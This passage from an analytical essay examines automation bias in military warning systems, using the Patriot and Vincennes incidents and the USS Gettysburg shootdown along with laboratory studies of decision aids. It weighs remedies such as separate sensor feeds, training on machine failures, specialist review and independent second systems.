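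The board also pointed out that real attacks were rare. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each missile. Even if the software had mistaken just one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would have produced about two false targets. Hawley's figure that 18 percent of Patriot's engagements hit friendly aircraft (2 of 11) is correct but is a poor measure of how often the software was wrong.

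By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had changed the training to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question the software's classification of a track. But the training was not much longer than before, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. In 2010 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, had reported that Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training". More practice might therefore help only if the system also becomes easier to understand.

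### The airliner that was climbing

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The airliner was climbing normally along its route to Dubai when two missiles from the Vincennes hit it seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers and displays. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the system's tapes with what the crew remembered. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles struck.

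| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet; 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling; 7,800 feet |

The crew's memories are weaker evidence of what they saw at the time than the tapes are. Investigators found that one man's figure of 7,800 feet matched the aircraft's altitude as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. But crew members had also reported a descent before the launch. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public, mistakenly, that the aircraft had been diving.

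### Where the altitude appeared

The captain and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed aircraft and ships as symbols on a map, with a line for speed and direction, but could not show altitude as it changed. To see an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select its track and look at a small text readout on an individual console, which also listed the track number, position, course, speed, range, IFF replies and other details.

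An operator who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing therefore had to remember one altitude and compare it with a later one. This is easy in a quiet room, but it was harder aboard the Vincennes. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring a working gun to bear, books and loose equipment were falling off desks, and many people were talking on the same internal voice circuit.

Some of the crew read the airliner's altitude correctly. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave it as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Investigators found that the altitude reports reaching the captain, Will Rogers, were also correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who coordinated information about air tracks began calling out that it was descending. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

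Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking it. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, wrote that a quick look at the readout "directly in front of him" would have shown the adviser that the altitude was increasing. The adviser said he had had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Rogers did not normally use the readouts, because he thought the operators were better trained to read them, and his own display was set to follow the gunboats.

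### Stress, expectation or a slip

The inquiry brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the difference between the tapes and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and someone had already identified this aircraft as an F-14. An attacking fighter might well descend towards the ship.

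The investigators also offered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have read out the range instead of the altitude, or listeners may have mistaken one for the other. The two were easy to confuse at that point because the airliner was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet. Anyone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet would have concluded that the aircraft was descending.

The evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and both could be. The medical team arrived after the hearings closed, and the U.S. Department of Defense report says only that stress and distortion "may have played a major role". Three other people on watch supported the petty officer's account, but it is unclear whether any of them read the altitude independently. An expectation of attack would help explain why nobody corrected a slip. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away and not engaged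 with the gunboats, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat to his ship.

The reviewers also disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered the warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers.

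### The separate readout that was wrong

The identification as an F-14 came from a separate IFF readout that was misleading, although similar unmerged sensor readings had helped officers catch the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980.

The Vincennes had two ways of seeing an aircraft's IFF replies. The main computers matched each reply to a track, and they recorded only a civilian-type code for the airliner throughout its flight. An operator could also send queries from a separate control unit, which picked up replies from a particular distance. Selecting an aircraft set that distance, but the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the unit stayed set to the airport's distance. When the unit displayed a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, the operator attributed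 it to the airliner. The investigators thought the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground, its signal carried further than normal by unusual atmospheric conditions.

The merged data were therefore right, and the operator misinterpreted the less processed signal because they had overlooked how the equipment worked. They could read the code but also needed to know where it came from. Separate evidence can introduce new errors, and a crew that expects an attack may believe a false signal more readily than a true one.

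The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how a sailor also looked for the flight in the airline timetable but overlooked it, partly because the control room was dark, the flight was late and Bandar Abbas was in a different time zone from Dubai.

### Changing the displays and the training

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens. He also asked it to study whether the separate IFF unit could follow a selected track automatically. Crowe, who had seen a reconstruction of the incident, thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without shifting attention between displays. He wanted the Navy to look at adding a simple label, such as "ascending" or "descending". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Secretary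 of Defense promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

A label such as "ascending" would be processed data, but in this case it would have been more useful than the numbers because the officers needed to know the direction at a glance. Making data readable may therefore require more processing, as long as people can still check the result.

Fogarty also proposed that crews practise with target drones that fly like airliners, close to others that behave like attackers, and that the Navy review how it taught IFF operators to use the equipment. But the inquiry judged most of the Vincennes crew experienced and qualified, with one exception in a key air-defence post, and the adviser who passed on the false report knew how to read an altitude. Training crews to read a display is not enough unless they also learn to check an alarming report when a colleague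 sounds certain.

A general rule to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have helped in only one of these cases, because the Patriot crews needed to doubt their software and the Vincennes crew needed to believe theirs instead of one another. The Patriot crews had too little evidence and too little training in judging false alarms. The Vincennes crew had the evidence, but the display made it hard to use and the senior officers did not look at it. Access to data helps only if people know what the data mean and can read them in the time available.

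Missile-warning officers have some advantages over both crews. They usually have several minutes to assess a warning, nobody is shooting at them, and they report attacks instead of firing weapons. But an officer who receives a few ambiguous tracks during an international crisis might be as ready to see an attack as the Vincennes crew was.

### The Gettysburg

A more recent inquiry, which the Navy published in December 2025, describes some of the same problems. On the night of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected and survived, and missed the other. According to The Washington Times (2025), the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that should have shown they were friendly.

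Equipment failures made recognition harder. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser's IFF system malfunctioned, as did the radar on an aircraft supporting it. A helicopter landing had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage, and the watch was changing over. Still, Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had.

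Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says the captain had "low situational awareness" and describes a longer pattern of rushed training. According to the U.S. Navy summary, the causes were too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people did not challenge a mistaken decision strongly enough. In the Vincennes case, too, the people around the captain had better information than the report he acted on.

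The investigators also found that members of the Gettysburg's watch did not understand the timing of that night's air operation or the plan for the jets' return, which no sensor could have shown them. If they had known when to expect their own aircraft, they would have had good reason to question the unknown contacts, even with the IFF system out of order. In March 1980, by contrast, supervisors immediately recognised two missile warnings as false because they knew that tests were under way.

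## Whether access to sensor data and practice would restore error-catching

The officers near the captain of the Vincennes had the airliner's correct altitude on their consoles but did not look at it. Their case suggests that the simplest remedy for a merged display, keeping the sensor data within officers' reach, may fail if officers don't check the data. A second remedy is to keep officers in practice at reading it. Psychologists have tested versions of both remedies, many of them on engineering students managing a simulated spacecraft.

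### Checking a diagnosis that is wrong

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology had students supervise a simulated life-support system that ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then came on, and software gave a diagnosis. Students could order the repair at once or first check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer recorded exactly what each student had checked. Students also had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

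In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave 42 students one of three versions of fault-diagnosis software and had another 14 work without it. All 56 had already trained to diagnose faults by hand. The researchers told the students with the software that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. The software diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without the software diagnosed the same fault correctly.

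The 18 students who erred had independent data, fresh skills and an explicit warning. Eleven of them had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the numbers without taking them in. To find out, they ran a second experiment in which they stopped the simulation as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen.

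Eleven of the 88 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. Four of the other five could not correctly recall what they had looked at, and three of those four remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and followed it anyway for no clear reason.

Four people is a small sample, and they may have misremembered what they saw. A student who had just accepted a diagnosis might have filled in a reading to match it. But only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar gaps in memory, and the timing in the first experiment supports the same explanation.

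Two earlier experiments with the same simulation gave very different error rates. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 74 percent of participants did.

| Experiment | People | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of those, had checked everything needed |
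|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner, Hüper and Manzey | 24 | 21% | A minority |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first | 42 | 43% | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second | 88 | 13% | 45% |

These figures vary too widely to forecast how warning officers would perform. The kinds of checks people skipped are more useful. Students in the first experiment opened 98 percent of the readings they needed when two were enough to confirm a diagnosis. When they also had to adjust the system and watch the result, they completed 91 percent of the steps, and those using the most automated version skipped the most.

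Comparing a blank sensor indication with a count of 200 missiles beside it is easier than any of the checks in these experiments, because the officer does not have to open anything or remember one reading while looking at the other. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on the value of a screen of returns that officers can choose to open than on that of the side-by-side boards of 1980.

Images are harder to check than valve readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.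 All of them could see the images they were rating. Experience helped somewhat, which is an argument for maintaining the skill, but even the most experienced readers made errors on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

### Saying what is happening or what to do

If people follow software too readily, designers could have it only describe the situation and let the person choose what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested this on 27 pilots who each flew 20 simulated approaches, most of them with ice building up on the wings or the tail. Wing ice and tail ice call for different responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display with instructions for responding. The aids were right 70 percent of the time.

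Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. In one comparison, the stall rate was 30 percent without an aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information. The simulator shook differently for each kind of ice, so pilots could feel evidence against the display, but many followed it anyway.

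Crocoll and Coury found a similar difference in 1990 with a simulated air-defence task, in which wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information about a target's status. Rovira and colleagues found the same difference in 2007 with military command decisions.

The Berlin experiments found no clear difference between three versions of the software in how many students followed a wrong diagnosis. One version only diagnosed the fault, another also listed what to do, and the third carried out the repair once the student approved. Of the 14 students using each version, 6, 7 and 5 respectively followed the wrong diagnosis. With groups that small, the experiments could have missed a real difference. The numbers may also be similar because all three versions gave the same wrong diagnosis, and students who believed it had made their mistake before any advice about what to do could affect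 them.

A fused missile count is a status display in this sense, since it describes an attack without recommending a response. Officials who promise that AI will inform officers but not advise them are choosing the less harmful kind of display. But in the icing experiment, even inaccurate status displays made pilots perform worse than they did with no display.

Changing the order in which officers see information might help more. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, found that time pressure worsened people's decisions, and that an aid could partly offset this only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. A warning display could follow the same order by showing the separate satellite and radar indications, asking the officer for a judgement, and then revealing the fused result. This would add a few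 seconds, and an officer might cling to a mistaken first judgement, but the officer would at least have made that judgement without seeing the machine's result.

### Practising on the machine's mistakes

In the second Berlin experiment, the software gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The effect on checking also lasted. Among students who worked the full two hours, those who had seen the early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings and the others opened 92 percent, even though the first group's trust had largely recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses.

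Two hours is short compared with an officer's posting, and none of these experiments retested participants a year later. The effect also depends on which failure people have experienced. Bahner and colleagues warned all their participants that the software might fail, but only half experienced failures in training, when the software missed two of ten faults and sounded no alarm. When it later missed a fault during the test, 18 percent of those who had experienced failures didn't notice in time, compared with 80 percent of those who had only been warned. The groups were nearly equal on the second missed fault, presumably because those who had only been warned had learned from the first.

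But experience of missed alarms did not protect people against a wrong diagnosis, which about three-quarters of both groups followed. In an earlier experiment by the same team, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the software gave no alarm. People seem to learn which part of a machine to distrust, instead of becoming more careful in general.

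An exercise programme built around false attacks would therefore do little to prepare officers for a sensor that has stopped working. It would have to include each kind of failure separately, such as stray test data, a corrupted line, glare, falling debris and a failed sensor. Officers would still be unprepared for any failure the planners had not thought of.

Telling people to be careful is much cheaper but seems to achieve little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. The Berlin results suggest that this conclusion is too pessimistic about training that includes real failures, which reduced the errors without eliminating them. But they support the conclusion about instructions, since every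 student with the software had been warned.

Training people to doubt warnings can also lead them to dismiss a real attack. Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on nuclear detonation sensors, worry about that mistake in *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018). They recall that two radar operators in Hawaii reported a huge formation of aircraft on the morning of 7 December 1941, and headquarters told them the planes were friendly. A modern watch officer who thinks a surprise nuclear attack very unlikely might also look for a harmless explanation, and an enemy could supply one or cause a series of false alarms beforehand.

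Nuño and Standley complain that American nuclear exercises follow scripts written months ahead, in which a crisis builds slowly and everyone expects the attack. They want unannounced exercises with cyberattacks and little time to react. Such exercises could also include false warnings. Officers who face convincing attacks and convincing errors in unpredictable order have to learn to tell the two apart, whereas practising only with errors might just make them slower to believe any warning.

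### Taking the work back for a while

Another way to keep people involved is to return a task to them from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using three half-hour sessions on the flight simulation in which earlier work had found complacency. Some participants temporarily took back manual control of the engine-monitoring task, based on either a model fixed in advance or how well they were doing. Both methods improved participants' monitoring of the automation.

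A related experiment with 24 non-pilots shifted functions between person and machine in short cycles. Performance improved, with no sign that it suffered after the return to manual control. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites several studies reporting that such schemes also reduce workload and maintain skills.

Most of this evidence comes from steering and monitoring tasks, which have a clear manual version. In a command post, the nearest equivalent to manual practice would be for an officer to assess events with the fused result switched off, using the separate sensor indications or a sensor site's spoken report. For a site crew, it would be classifying tracks before the filter removes the likely false ones.

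Working by hand for practice worsens performance on ordinary days. In the first Berlin experiment, students with the software diagnosed nearly 100 percent of the routine faults correctly, while those without it managed about 91 percent. When the first group had to work by hand again, their workload rose, most of all for those who had used the most automated version. A command post could not accept a drop of that size in a live warning, so it would need more staff, with a second officer using the fused display while the first practised.

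### False targets in live work

Airport screeners face a similar problem, since real weapons seldom appear in passengers' bags. People are worse at detecting things they rarely see, largely because they become readier to answer "no". Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a harmless bag. Whether the screener stops the bag or lets it through, the system immediately reveals that the weapon was not real.

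Screeners get more targets this way, and feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. Airports also use the results to measure each screener's detection rate, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. This measurement might be the most valuable part for missile warning, because no public figures show how well crews tell launches from clutter. The technique's basic idea is older than airport screening. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested something like it for radar operators.

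The insertions have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes several faults that can reveal that an image is artificial. A weapon may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle above neatly packed clothes. A screener could learn to recognise these faults instead of weapons. Likewise, an artificial launch in infrared data would need the right brightness, movement and background, or a crew might learn to spot the imitation instead.

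Airports can also insert a false target safely, because the worst result is a short delay for one passenger. A false attack in a warning system spreads beyond one screen. The November 1979 alarm was a simulated attack on live displays, and deliberately inserting attacks would routinely recreate that fault. Software could block any report based on an inserted event, but a faulty block could let a false report out or stop a real one.

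Inserting more attacks might also train officers in the wrong habit. Frequent fake weapons encourage screeners to say "yes" more readily, which they need to do, but an officer trying to catch a false attack needs to get better at saying "no" when the evidence is poor. It would make more sense to insert the machine's errors, such as sunlit clouds labeled "launch".

The safest place for this practice is a separate console with no outgoing lines, where crews work through recorded events during quiet parts of a shift. Because they would know the events were not live, they would not learn to stay alert on the live system, but they could practise telling a launch from clutter and find out at once whether they were right. Supervisors would still have to keep practice separate from live work. Nuño and Standley have seen training rules confuse crews about what is real, to the point that some may think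 first of their rest requirements in an actual emergency.

### Leaving the reading to specialists

Both remedies so far assume that the officer who receives the assessment also reads the evidence behind it. It may be more realistic to divide the work. Sensor-site crews, who already have practice reading sensor data, could judge each serious event from the sensor's own tracks and images and report their opinion by voice before seeing the fused result. The command-post officer would then need only enough knowledge to understand the report and ask what evidence supports it.

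Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about teams suggests that the site crew's agreement may add little if the crew sees the machine's answer first. A useful report from the crew would describe what they could see, such as a plume moving as expected or a bright patch that stayed with a bank of cloud, instead of repeating "high confidence", as NORAD did in the Mount Hebo alarm.

Consulting specialists takes time, although a half-hour missile flight allows a conversation of a minute or so. Specialists are also less independent than they were when several ground stations processed the satellite data separately. A crew that sees only the tracks that passed the filter cannot tell the command post what the filter removed, and specialists cannot see anything the sensor did not record.

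Separate sensor indications require much less skill and time. But as the earlier worked example showed, they help little when glare or debris causes a false reading in the sensor itself. Specialists could help most in those cases, so the two remedies complement each other.

### Letting a machine do the checking

Software might be a better checker than any of these people. In the Berlin experiments, students with an accurate aid beat students without one on every routine measure of diagnosis. Rieger and Manzey found that people using a highly reliable aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, because they overruled it when it was right or otherwise used it poorly. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the familiar result that, in an air-traffic task, people with an aid made fewer errors than unaided people when the aid was right and more when it was wrong. If people lose much of an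 aid's benefit and also fail to catch its mistakes, they may contribute little as checkers.

Some checks suit a machine. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with NORAD's missile count would have detected the false numbers of June 1980 before any officer saw them. It would not have helped in November 1979, because the false attack was in NORAD's computer, so the count and the messages agreed.

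A simple calculation illustrates how much shared faults matter. Suppose a warning system produces 1,000 false alarms and a second system checks each one. Leaving aside any faults the two systems share, the second wrongly confirms 1 percent of the alarms. Suppose that a person, by comparison, accepts 43 percent of them, as the students did in the first Berlin experiment.

| Who checks the 1,000 false alarms | False alarms that get through |
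|---|---|
| A person | 430 |
| A second system that shares no faults with the first | 10 |
| A second system that shares the cause of one false alarm in ten | 109 |
| That second system, then the person | 47 |

If the two systems share the cause of only a tenth of the false alarms, the second system passes about eleven times as many as it would if they shared none, nearly all of them from the shared faults. It is still a better checker than the person unless the systems share the cause of more than about 42 percent of the false alarms.

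The numbers are illustrative, and they understate the person's performance in one respect, since warning officers have done much better than 57 percent at noticing that every sensor was blank. The last row also depends on the person being no more likely to be fooled by the shared faults than by the others, which might not be true of glare. But the calculation suggests that a second machine is worth including, and that its value depends mainly on where its errors come from.

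Building the second system differently helps, but two programs from different companies could still make the same mistake if they received the same corrupted data or learned from the same logs, which contain no real mass attack. A simple program with its own connection to the sensors might be more useful for catching errors than a sophisticated one that takes its data from the first system. Dual phenomenology follows the same reasoning by using sensors that rely on different physical effects to confirm an attack.

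Designers must also decide what happens when the systems disagree. Nuño and Standley describe a "silent sensor syndrome" in the satellite network that detects nuclear explosions, where ground software may require several sensors to agree before it reports anything. If two sensors each detect 90 percent of events independently, at least one of them will detect 99 percent, but both will detect only 81 percent. Suppressing every warning on which the systems disagree therefore reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. It would be safer to pass the warning on and show the officer that the systems disagree, but then someone must be able to judge why.

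*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes a cycle in which supervising automation erodes operators' skills, the operators then intervene poorly, and their organisations respond by automating more. Each step can look sensible given the evidence at the time. If a military compares a good machine with officers who no longer practise, the machine will do better, but the comparison will be little evidence of how well officers would do with practice and a separate sensor feed.

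### More time to decide

Every check takes time, and Rieger and Manzey's experiments confirm that people make worse decisions in a hurry. The time pressure comes partly from policy. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Nuño and Standley quote, kept part of the American force on alert with "the option of launching those forces promptly". A president who wants to launch land-based missiles before an incoming attack destroys them has to decide within the attacking missiles' half-hour flight.

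Without that aim, officers could wait for more evidence. Radars would confirm or fail to confirm the satellite report, site crews could study the images, and the predicted time of impact would pass. Sensors on the GPS satellites could then detect any nuclear explosion by its flash, electromagnetic pulse and radiation. Nuño and Standley say that these sensors, which rely on different physics from infrared tracking and radar, very rarely give false alarms.

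Waiting that long means accepting that an attack might destroy the land-based missiles, any bombers still on the ground and fixed command posts. Nuño and Standley think a credible ability to respond promptly deters such an attack. Experiments on displays cannot determine whether that deterrence is worth the added risk of acting on a false warning, because that is a question of strategy. Extra time would make an officer's errors less dangerous with any display, but it would help the officer catch them only if new evidence could still arrive separately from the fused result.

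| Remedy | Test data or a faulty chip | Glare or debris that fools a sensor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor indications | Strong, if the feed avoids the fault | Weak, unless another kind of sensor should have detected the attack | Officers must keep looking and know when a blank means something |
| Every officer trained to read returns | Strong, but more than the task needs | Some help | Long training and constant practice |
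| Specialist crews reporting independently | Strong | Probably the best human check | Staff, and a minute or so for each serious event |
| A second system | Strong, if it has its own data | Strong only with a different kind of sensor | Money, and a rule for disagreements |
| A posture that allows more time | Other checks can finish | Later evidence can settle it | Forces that might not survive the wait |
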